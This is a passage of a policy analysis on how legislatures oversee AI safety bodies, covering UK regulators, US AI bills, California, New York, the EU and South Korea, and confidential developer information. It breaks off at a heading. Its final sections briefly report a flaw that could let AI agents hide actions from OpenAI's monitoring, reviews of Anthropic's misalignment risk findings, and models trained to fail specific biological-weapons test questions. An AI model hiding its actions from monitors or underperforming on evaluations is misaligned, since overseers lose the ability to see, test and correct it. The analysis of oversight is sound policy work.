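Many of the 35 regulators that no committee called were small, and a regulator that isn't called may be doing its job well. But the committees' attention did not match the risks that regulators oversee. The Financial Conduct Authority gave evidence 36 times and the energy regulator, Ofgem, 24 times, while the Food Standards Agency appeared three times and the Office for Nuclear Regulation twice. The Health and Social Care Committee, which oversees more regulators than any other committee, had not held a general session with any of them since 2019.

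In a quiet year, an AI safety body would probably resemble the nuclear regulator more than Ofgem, because its work is technical and its successes are mostly incidents prevented. The AI Security Institute gets plenty of attention now because AI is in the news, but a legislature writing a statute has to plan for years when AI gets little coverage.

The count covers only hearings, so it would miss cases where a committee's staff read an annual report, found nothing alarming and reasonably advised against a hearing. But the interviews by Gill and colleagues give little reason to think that this explains most of the gap. Some committees did not know which regulators they were responsible for, and the government had no complete public list.

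The Lords committee wanted a new statutory body, an Office for Regulatory Performance, to review regulators routinely and advise Parliament, much as the National Audit Office (NAO) does on public spending. The government's reply was due in April, according to Bishop's *House of Lords report provides clear direction for regulatory reform*, but the UK government's *Government responses to proposals in House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee* (2024) is dated 16 May. The government published a White Paper with it, *Smarter regulation*, which promised a register of regulators and a council for regulators and ministers to discuss strategy. The White Paper also asked regulators to show how they supported economic growth.

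A general election brought in a new government, which said in September 2024 that it would reconsider. The minister told the Lords, according to Hansard, that a planned Regulatory Innovation Office would not be the independent overseer the committee had asked for. In its 2025 Action Plan, the UK government conceded that regulators had different and inconsistent accountability arrangements, but the plan's main aim was to cut costs for business. By May 2026, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee had made a more modest request in *Time is money* (2026), for a few clear performance measures for each regulator that Parliament could use to hold it to account. These would at least make an annual report quicker to read. For an AI safety body, though, a simple count of models tested could reward many shallow tests over a few thorough ones.

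### Whether hearings change what agencies do

In American research, Feinstein found that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies. The British evidence is mixed and consists mostly of testimony and individual cases. Dame Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of Ofcom, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that yearly sessions with a Commons committee had affected how Ofcom thought about its business plan. If she was right, a hearing on last year's work can influence next year's plan without any formal consultation. But she gave no example of a changed plan, and former regulators have some reason to speak well of Parliament.

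People who prepare for hearings are more cynical in private. In *Parliament and Regulators*, Gill (2025) quotes one who said "The aim is no headlines" and explained that the organisation sends someone to be as boring as possible. Another said that members jump from question to question without pressing very hard. Gill and colleagues heard similar complaints from the parliamentary side. They were told that members often did not know the regulator's powers, so part of the session was spent explaining them, and that few members attended when there was no scandal.

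Ofgem is the best documented case of scrutiny that worked, although committees improved the response to a crisis only after it had cost customers money. In 2018 Ofgem identified weaknesses in the finances of new energy suppliers, but it was slow to tighten its rules. Twenty-nine suppliers later collapsed, which cost customers an estimated £2.7 billion. According to Gill and colleagues, Parliament then pushed Ofgem to act on a surge in forced installations of prepayment meters and to look again at protecting customers' credit balances with suppliers.

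The Treasury Committee has used specialist advisers to examine a regulator's reports before they were final. After the financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority investigated the failures of two banks, the Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, which meant examining its own supervision. In 2011 and 2013 the committee placed advisers inside the authority, where they had access to papers and staff and read drafts of the reports. Lord Tyrie, who chaired the committee, later argued that they had considerable influence on the text. He was judging his own initiative, but the advisers could compare the drafts with the evidence behind them, which addressed a weakness of self-reporting.

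### The case for waiting, and the cost of it

Reporting afterwards has advantages over consultation. The body can begin work at once, and there is no draft for legislators to bargain over or developers to lobby against. Legislators can also judge the plan by its results. A year after the body adopts a new method for testing biological risks, a committee can ask what the method found, instead of guessing from a draft whether it will work.

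That last advantage is smaller for a body meant to prevent rare disasters. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the body's tests are good, since there might have been none even without the tests. Reports are more informative about frequent failures, such as missed deadlines or models that others broke after the body had cleared them.

The main objection is that the legislature learns of an error only after it has done harm. How long that takes depends on more than the reporting interval. The break-even calculation allowed 12 months for a yearly report to reveal a serious error and three more to correct it. But this happens only if the report arrives, the author admits the error, and somebody who understands the admission reads it. Call the chances of these a, b and r. If they are independent of one another and stay the same each year, an error lasts on average

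T = 12 / (a × b × r) + 3 months.

When all three are certain, T is 15 months. If instead 90 per cent of reports arrive, 60 per cent of those admit the error and a competent reader sees half of those, the product is 0.27 and T rises to about 47 months. These numbers are invented, but none looks absurdly pessimistic compared with the British record.

If errors last that long and the other assumptions are unchanged, consultation is worth a two-month delay when legislators catch at least 7 per cent of serious errors in a draft, down from 22 per cent before. But a committee that doesn't read reports probably won't read drafts either, which weakens the case for consultation. Still, a legislature can't count a reporting duty as a substitute for consultation until it knows who will read the reports. Errors may also last longer than the formula suggests, because a committee that ignores this year's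 report is likely to ignore the next one.

### Forcing a correction

Defenders of reporting afterwards can argue that legislators don't have to rely on the body's own account. Complaints may reveal an error before the body's report does, and one former committee chair told Gill and colleagues that waiting for a whistleblower or reporter to expose a problem "works pretty well". But members also said they learned much more from lobbying about how regulation affected companies than about how it affected consumers. This is the usual bias of fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to raise problems.

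Independent audit is a better check on candour because the auditor decides what to look for. GAO, for example, found that three of four agencies had skipped their yearly reviews, which the agencies had little reason to announce. In Britain, the NAO can examine how economically, efficiently and effectively most regulators use their resources. A cross-party group of members of Parliament sets the NAO's budget, so a government that dislikes its findings can't cut its funding. Its reports also have a ready audience in the Public Accounts Committee, which has the option to take them up before other committees do.

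Auditors have limits too. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office (NAO), told the Lords inquiry that the NAO lacked the resources to audit every major regulator every three years and had no plan to do so. Professor Julia Black of the London School of Economics added that value for money is not the same as regulatory performance. An AI safety body, for example, might spend its budget carefully on tests that measure the wrong thing. The Lords committee proposed a new office to address these limits. Gill and colleagues preferred to expand the NAO's work and give committees a unit of expert staff. Dame Meg Hillier, who then chaired the Public Accounts Committee, feared that a separate office might make others think that overseeing regulators was no longer their job.

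A legislature could avoid this argument for a single AI safety body by writing the audit into the Act, with a date for the first one and a right for the auditor to see test records as well as accounts. An audit every two years would make it riskier for the body to hide errors, which should raise b, the chance that the body admits an error in its own report, although the audit itself would not catch errors quickly.

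A sunset date, on which a law or power expires unless the legislature renews it, limits how long legislators can go without reviewing a body. If the body's powers lapse after three years, its supporters have to bring its record before the legislature within that time, which is shorter than the 47 months in the example. The threat of expiry only matters if the body would lose something, and CAISI has no statutory powers that could expire.

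Sunset dates also favour whoever benefits from inaction. A developer that dislikes being tested could keep a renewal bill off the agenda until the date passed, without having to persuade a majority to abolish the body. A safer sunset clause would apply only to the body's permission to spend above a fixed level or to start new programmes, and would let its testing powers continue. The legislature would still have a reason to read the reports, and testing would not stop if it ran out of time to pass a renewal.

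## What AI laws and bills require of the bodies they create

Legislators writing AI laws have so far relied mostly on reports. Two bills in the US House would create AI safety bodies, and neither would require the body to consult Congress on a plan. Both would let developers comment on the body's standards or rules before they are final. California and the European Union also rely on reports. South Korea requires a national AI plan, but a committee led by the president approves it.

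The American bills will lapse if they haven't become law by the time a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Sponsors often reintroduce a lapsed bill with much of its old wording, so the clauses are still worth reading closely.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would put CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would stay in NIST, and the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director. It would test American developers' models under voluntary agreements, assess models from foreign adversaries and support NIST's work on voluntary standards. The director could not make or enforce rules.

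The bill requires the center's director to consult the White House science office, three departments and the intelligence agencies on the center's work in general. The director must also consult AI developers before publishing any standard, guideline or best practice. The bill also gives developers a say in the research that accompanies the definition of a "covered frontier system". This definition determines which models the center concentrates on. No clause requires the director to consult Congress.

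Consulting developers makes sense, because they know their own systems and can ignore a voluntary standard they find unworkable. But the bill gives universities, independent security researchers, and the hospitals and banks that might depend on these models no similar right to be consulted. A committee that saw the draft standards could ask what those groups thought of them.

The bill lets the director send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, but it doesn't provide for sending them directly to a congressional committee. It also makes publishing test results optional. If the administration paused CAISI's public reports again, as it did in June 2026, the bill would give Senator Budd no stronger grounds to object than he had then.

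The Commerce Secretary may also, but need not, study whether to move the center out of NIST and whether it needs more money or authority. If the Secretary does the study, two committees must receive it within 30 days of its completion.

### A report that can arrive before its year begins

The center's main duty to Congress appears to be ordinary reporting afterwards. Each year the Commerce Secretary must report to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee on the center's budget for the fiscal year, its consultations with agencies and developers, and any goals, priorities and metrics that guide its work. The report also assesses international competition, staffing gaps and new AI capabilities that could affect national security.

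The deadline makes this closer to advance notice. The report on a fiscal year is due within 90 days of the president's budget for that year, which the president must by law submit by the first Monday in February. For fiscal year 2028, that is 1 February 2027, so the report would be due by 2 May. The fiscal year starts on 1 October, so two committees would know the center's goals about five months before it began spending that year's money on them.

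The date also suits the budget process, since the House can begin debating spending bills on 15 May. A committee that thought the center was neglecting biological risks could press for a condition on its funding while the bill could still be amended. By contrast, the yearly performance report that departments must already send Congress can arrive almost 17 months after a decision. A drafter should therefore consider when a document is due before considering whether the statute calls it a plan or a report.

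One of the clause's weaknesses is that it sends the report to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which write the center's governing law, but not to the Appropriations Committees, which write its spending bill. Somebody on the Science Committee would have to pass the report to them within days for it to affect the bill's first drafts.

The deadline also moves with the president's budget, which is often late. The detailed budget for fiscal year 2026 came out on 30 May 2025, so a report due 90 days later would have been due on 28 August, when the House is supposed to have already finished its spending bills. If the president submitted a budget after 3 July, the report wouldn't be due until after the fiscal year had begun. A fixed date, such as 1 May, would remove this problem.

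The report for fiscal year 2027 can't give any advance notice, because that year began in October 2026.

The bill also does not require the center to have a plan. The report must describe "any goals, priorities, and metrics", so a center that had set none would have nothing to describe. If the committees comment, the center does not have to reply, and it may change its goals the day after the report arrives. A short addition to the clause, giving the committees 45 days to comment and requiring the center to answer in writing, would ensure that they were consulted before new goals took effect. This would cause hardly any delay, because the center would keep working under the previous year's goals in the meantime.

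The report also contains very little about the center's past work. The Secretary need not list the models tested, the tests abandoned or the developers that refused access. The committees would learn the center's plans for the next year, but would have to ask at a hearing whether it had kept its promises from the year before. The Secretary writes the report rather than the director, so the department can edit it before Congress sees it.

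The whole section, including the duty to report, would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the section would lapse in December 2031, after five reports that could have arrived before the fiscal years they covered. The authorisation to spend $20 million a year would nominally run nine months longer, until September 2032. The bill does not require a review before the section expires. The administration could probably keep the center going without a statute, as it does now, so Congress would lose its report but the center would not necessarily close.

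The U.S. House of Representatives received the bill as H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026, and the Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte offered amendments to raise the funding to $100 million a year and to remove a limit on hiring technical experts, then withdrew both. He said nobody yet knew how much money CAISI needed. Roll Call's account of the meeting mentions no discussion of the center's obligations to Congress.

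Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the AI bills the committee approved that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte thought they could be combined into a single bill ready for a vote in December. The bill was still not law in early December.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with the power to write binding rules for companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders restricting a model, and would have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days.

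The bill relies heavily on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers' safety arrangements. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. To get a licence, a verifier would have to give the under secretary a plan setting out its benchmarks, methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications. The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and could ask expert panels for advice.

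The bill doesn't require the under secretary to write a plan, list priorities, set a schedule for reviewing licences or consult a committee. The under secretary would not have to explain any priorities to Congress in advance, even though private verifiers would have to explain their methods to the government before the under secretary judged them.

The appointment clause makes this gap more serious. The office appears in a single line of the bill's definitions, which says the Secretary appoints the under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the president nominates all other Commerce under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. It also notes that the bill gives the office no funding, no special hiring powers and only a narrow right to charge fees.

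The Constitution allows Congress to let department heads appoint lesser officials, so the arrangement is probably lawful. But Congress would give up the confirmation hearing, at which senators can ask a nominee about priorities and withhold their votes until they get an answer. If the office has no duty to consult, the hearing could be the only time its head had to discuss plans with legislators before carrying them out.

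The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue rules on the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. These rules would include many of the choices normally made in a strategic plan, such as what developers must look for and what counts as an adequate check, although the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this authority "narrow".

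Under ordinary rulemaking law, the under secretary would publish drafts and take comments from anyone. Members of Congress could comment too, but they would have no more right to an answer than a developer. If the comment period lasted 60 days, the office would have about four months left to hire staff, write all three drafts and revise them. This supports the LessWrong essay's argument that a new office will struggle to meet the deadline.

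Congress would see the finished rules before they took effect, because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires federal agencies to send it their final rules. Major rules must normally wait at least 60 days before taking effect. Congress can cancel a rule by passing a resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. Reviewing a final rule this way is a poor substitute for commenting on a draft. Britain's rule for the FCA and PRA could be used here almost unchanged. The under secretary could notify named committees when a draft came out and answer their comments in writing. The committees could comment during the same 60 days as everyone else, so this would add no delay.

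The bill goes further on reporting. From 1 January 2028, the under secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly summary of serious safety incidents, with companies' names removed. Developers would have to report most such incidents to the under secretary within 72 hours, so Congress could learn of one up to a year after the executive did. The committees would also receive a report every six months on any emergency orders. None of these reports would cover the under secretary's ordinary work, such as how many licences the office refused or how often it found a developer's safety framework inadequate.

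GAO would report every year on the verifiers. Its first report would go to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee within a year of enactment. In it, GAO would count the licensed organisations, judge whether they had enough capacity and assess how independent they were from the AI industry. Because GAO works for Congress, the Commerce Department couldn't rewrite its findings. But the licensing rules might not be ready until six months after enactment, so GAO might have few verifiers to examine in its first report. GAO's task also doesn't extend to the under secretary who licenses the verifiers.

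The bill has no expiry date. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte told a broadband industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November, Saxena reported.

### Trahan's revision and the split between two bodies

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of changes to the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the changes would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. They would also expand independent verification and keep state laws that are stronger than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without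 Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

An office is a better foundation for oversight than a line in the definitions, and the power to order corrections would make that oversight more pressing. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the full text had not been published. An office's duties to plan, consult and report depend on exact wording, so the outline doesn't show whether Congress would hear more from this office than from the original under secretary. Members who want a consultation clause have a good opportunity to ask for one before the text is published.

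Both bills come from the 269-page draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft would have established CAISI by statute, with $100 million a year for three years. CAISI's director would have had broadly the same powers that the FRONTIER Act gives the new under secretary. As many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over the draft, so it was divided into 11 bills.

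Dividing the legislation was a sensible way to get the pieces through committee, but it could put two AI safety bodies in one department. In the House, the Science Committee would receive the center's yearly report, while the Energy and Commerce Committee would receive GAO's reports on the verifiers and copies of emergency orders. Only the Senate Commerce Committee is named as a recipient for both bodies. If the center and the under secretary adopted conflicting priorities, no House committee would be sure to have both sets of documents.

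### Other proposals in Congress

The Future of AI Innovation Act was an earlier attempt to put the centre's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, into law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the 2024 version that July, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Five months later the administration changed the institute's name and mission without a vote. Committee approval therefore does not guarantee that a bill will become law, and the AI Security and Innovation Act will also lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends.

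Members have since proposed several other places for AI oversight. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would hold the main power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Department of Homeland Security | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency, under Commerce Department rules | Introduced on 10 November 2026 and sent to two House committees |
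| ROOT CAUSE Act | An investigations board in CISA, the cybersecurity agency | Introduced in the House |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department | Outline published, full text not released |
| National AI Charter Act | Federal charters, with Congress approving the largest companies | Framework only |

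The Kill Switch Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to consult Commerce and intelligence officials before ordering a shutdown. Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsors the bill and joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants it passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He is also drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing.

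The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible extension of 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This rule protects developers from endless delay, but it also makes safety depend on staffing, since an agency without enough reviewers would let models through by default. The committees could learn how often that happened from a report on missed deadlines.

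The ROOT CAUSE Act comes closer to requiring a plan. Its board would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and could open a case only by majority vote. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would have to publish the criteria it used to select cases, and the bill provides for regular congressional oversight. Even if no legislator saw the criteria in draft, publishing them would provide a useful check on a body that sets its own agenda, because a committee could ask why the board had ignored an incident that seemed to meet them.

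The Senate bill, by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory for developers above a computing threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that these developers would have to submit their models before putting them on the market.

### Congressional approval of company charters

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would give Congress a much larger role. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and Congress would have to approve the charters of companies valued at $1 billion or more. Congress would be approving companies rather than an AI safety body's plan.

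The proposal is attractive because a few elected officials would have to take public responsibility for letting a powerful company continue. Renewal would force a review every ten years even if nobody had complained. It also avoids the difficulty of controlling an agency that knows more than Congress does, because the agency wouldn't make the final decision.

But after *INS v. Chadha*, Congress would have to pass a law for each charter. Congress would handle far fewer charters than the deportation cases that overwhelmed it in the 1940s, but each would be harder to decide, and either House could put a company's future in doubt just by not voting. Every large developer would have a direct financial interest in the opinions of 535 legislators.

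A ten-year charter is also very long in this field, because companies that Congress approved in 2027 would be training quite different systems well before 2037. Unless Congress attached conditions that an agency could enforce during the charter, its influence would be greatest at approval, when it knew least about what the company would later build.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gave new duties to existing agencies instead of creating a regulator. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, and developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From January 2027, that office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary of incidents. The FRONTIER Act's incident report closely resembles this summary. California's attorney general must produce a similar yearly summary of whistleblower reports.

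A third report is more useful for planning. Each year the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the law's definitions, including which models and companies it covers. The department must consider technical developments and the views of academics, industry and others. It can't change the definitions itself, so legislators receive expert advice before they make the decision. Under most arrangements in this field, experts make the decision and legislators learn of it afterwards.

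New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said the new office would issue yearly reports. From 2028, Illinois requires yearly independent audits of large developers. These audits can give officials evidence that doesn't come from a developer's own staff, but they don't review the state agency that supervises the developer.

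States may have passed these laws partly because they require relatively little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Anthropic and OpenAI also helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, according to Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum, a news service. Neither point explains why the laws lack stronger duties towards legislatures, since a developer has no obvious reason to object when a regulator must show its plans to a committee. The drafters may have focused on companies and given little thought to the agencies.

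The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, could weaken the state reports. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers to report safety incidents. If California could no longer require such reports, the yearly summary for its legislature would have little to cover. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports, but the bill gives state legislatures no similar option. Trahan's revision would reduce this problem for states with stronger laws.

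### The European Union, South Korea and Ireland

The European Commission runs the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires no strategic plan from the office, but Article 112 sets a timetable of reviews. Once a year the Commission must consider whether the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses need changing, and send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. By 2 August 2028 it must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. It must review the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

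In 2028 the Commission will evaluate whether the body can do its job, a question the American bills leave out. The evaluation's weakness is that the body is part of the Commission. The Commission must take the positions of Parliament and the Council into account in its reviews, so members have a reason to adopt a position before the report is written. Four years is also a long wait for the first assessment of a body that supervises frontier developers.

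Parliament has a stronger power over some technical decisions. The Commission can change the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but either Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object. This is a report-and-wait provision that lets a single institution veto the change, which would be unconstitutional in the United States.

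South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the clearest example of a planning duty. Every three years the science minister must prepare a national AI plan after hearing from other ministries and local governments. A national AI committee chaired by the president must then approve it. This process imposes some discipline, because the minister has to set priorities in advance and defend them to colleagues. But the committee's approval is a check within the executive and doesn't replace scrutiny by the National Assembly.

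The EU AI Act also requires member states to name national authorities to enforce parts of it, and to report to the Commission every two years on whether those authorities have enough money and staff. It doesn't require the authorities to report to their own parliaments. In February 2026, Ireland's government published an outline of a bill that would create a national AI Office. Any duty for that office to consult or report to the Irish parliament would therefore have to come from Irish law.

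### Who can change the rules, and when powers expire

The table compares the four texts with the most detailed arrangements.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Approved by a House committee | In House committees | In force | In force, applying in stages |
| Is a plan required? | No, but a report describes any goals | No | No | No plan for the AI Office |
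| Who is consulted first? | Federal agencies, and developers on standards | The public, on draft rules | Academics, industry and others, on definitions | Parliament's and the Council's positions count in reviews |
| Who receives reports, and when? | Two committees, within 90 days of the president's budget | Congress yearly on incidents, two committees yearly on verifiers | Legislature, yearly from 2027 | Parliament and the Council, yearly and at longer intervals |
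| Who decides which models are covered? | The center | Congress, but the under secretary can raise the thresholds | Legislature, after yearly advice | Commission can change the threshold, subject to objection |
| Does it expire? | After five years | No | No | The Commission's delegated powers run for renewable five-year terms |

The row on coverage matters because a body can't plan for a model it can't examine. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the center would write its own definition and update it whenever it saw fit. This would let it make changes quickly, and mistakes would do limited harm because testing is voluntary. The FRONTIER Act sets a computing-power threshold in law and lets the under secretary raise it by regulation, but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law, but the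 under secretary could raise the threshold without a vote if developers lobbied for it.

California's arrangement is slower, but elected members receive the advice and make the decision themselves. The EU's is a reasonable compromise for a threshold that needs frequent adjustment, since the Commission can act without new legislation and Parliament can still block the change. An American version could let the under secretary raise or lower the threshold after notifying the committees and waiting a fixed period, although Congress would have to pass a new law to prevent the change.

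The expiry rules also differ in what happens if legislators do nothing. Under the American bill, H.R. 9363, the center's statute expires after five years unless Congress renews it. The Commission's delegated powers, which include changing the computing threshold, renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. The first term ends on 1 August 2029, and the Commission must report on its use of the powers at least nine months earlier, which gives Parliament time to debate the report before the deadline. Congress could keep the five-year expiry and require a similar report, so that members would have evidence about the center's work before deciding whether to renew its statute.

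## Informing legislators about developers' confidential and classified information

A duty to report achieves little if the body must leave out everything developers want to keep secret. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used Anthropic's internal data to study how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed parts of the report before publication. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for the whole text. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the omissions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

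The committee's chair answered the same day in a reply with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He recognised the case for not publishing the material but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic's reason for keeping the material from its rivals did not justify withholding it from Parliament.

### What withheld evidence can change

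METR's reviews of another document suggest that Byrne has good reason to persist. In its *Risk Report* (2026), which it published with redactions, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody gave them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

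The withheld examples did not change the verdict, but they weakened part of the support for it. This matters for planning because limited capability will no longer protect people once a more capable model arrives, and safety will then depend more on monitoring. A committee that had seen the examples might ask an AI safety body to test developers' monitoring first, while one that had read only the public version might let the body put off that testing for a year.

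Small differences between public and private wording can also matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

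The report that Byrne's committee wants probably has larger gaps. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk". Legislators who read METR's conclusion therefore can't judge whether they would have reached it themselves.

### Whom the secrecy is meant to keep out

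An AI safety body holds several kinds of information that it can't simply publish. A committee seldom needs all the details, and what it does need depends on the kind of information.

| Information | Danger in publishing it | What a committee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as how a developer trains its models | Rivals could copy the methods | Anything that changes the body's view of the risk |
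| Classified test results, for example on biological or nuclear weapons | Hostile states could learn what a model can do, or what the government knows | The results, in a secure room |
| Ways around a model's safeguards | Attackers could use them before the developer fixes them | How serious the flaw is, and whether anyone has checked the fix |
| Details of coming tests | Developers could prepare their models for them | The subjects, the cost and what the body has left out |

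The third row describes a situation that arose at OpenAI in summer 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI had patched the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. A committee would want to know that nobody outside the company had confirmed the fixes, but it would not need details of the exploit.

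Test plans need the most care, because the companies that would gain from seeing them also lobby the legislators who might read them. If a developer learns the exact questions in a biological weapons test, it can train its model to fail those questions without losing the underlying ability. A committee can judge whether biology deserves a third of the testing budget without seeing any of the questions. The body can disclose most of a plan once it has run the tests and retired them.

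There are also legitimate reasons to keep some information from legislators. Each additional person who sees it could leak it, and some members or their staff may own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Legislators may also publish confidential material deliberately. In 2018 a Commons committee compelled an American businessman visiting London to hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and then published many of them. The committee thought the public interest justified this. A developer aware of this case may reasonably want binding rules before it shares anything. Without such rules, it may share less with a body that relies on developers' consent.

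These reasons justify limits on who reads the information and how, but not keeping it from every legislator. Avoiding embarrassment is not a valid reason to withhold it, although a label such as "commercially sensitive" can easily hide that motive.

### The confidentiality clause in the AI Security and Innovation Act

The bill that would put CAISI into law deals with developers' information in a few lines. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, these rules cover whatever a developer gives the center's director for the center's testing and standards work:

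- The information is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records.
- Nobody may make it public without the developer's consent.
- No federal, state, local or tribal government may use it to regulate a related activity of the company.

A separate clause lets the director publish the center's evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate".

The protections are meant to encourage developers to share information, which is sensible because the center couldn't require them to. Developers would share little if they expected it to be published or used in a regulator's case against them. But the bill doesn't say what Congress may see.

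The exemption from information requests should not be an obstacle, because the Freedom of Information Act provides that it is "not authority to withhold information from Congress". The executive branch has long interpreted "Congress" here as the two Houses and their committees, so a member writing alone, as Senator Budd did, would probably have no more right to the records than a journalist.

The ban on making information public is less clear. American courts have generally distinguished between showing a document to a committee and publishing it. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a company tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee the company's estimates of natural gas reserves. A federal appeals court refused to block the disclosure because the company had not shown that the subcommittee would make the estimates public. But a cautious director, or one under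 orders from the White House, could cite the clause to withhold information until the committee issued a subpoena. Adding a sentence that says the clause does not prevent disclosure to named committees would settle the question.

The ban on regulatory use could cause more trouble. If the FRONTIER Act also passed, a new under secretary for AI security would regulate developers from the same department as the center. If a developer had shown the center evidence of a dangerous flaw, the under secretary apparently couldn't use that evidence against the developer. A committee that passed the evidence on would face the same objection. Congress could still pass a new law, because an earlier statute can't stop a later one, but that takes much longer than issuing an order.

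It is also unclear who owns a test result. An evaluation of an unreleased model depends on information from its developer. If the result counts as the developer's information, the company can block the disclosure of unfavorable findings about its own product. The center could publish freely about models it obtained without a developer's help, which may often be foreign. CAISI's published assessments in July 2026 were both of Chinese models, and this clause could make that imbalance permanent.

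Finally, the bill allows classified evaluations but does not provide for a classified report. It does not specify how the Commerce Secretary should handle goals or findings too sensitive for the ordinary yearly report, and the easiest course would be to leave them out. Even the general law on agencies' performance reports provides for a classified appendix.

### When a developer refuses access

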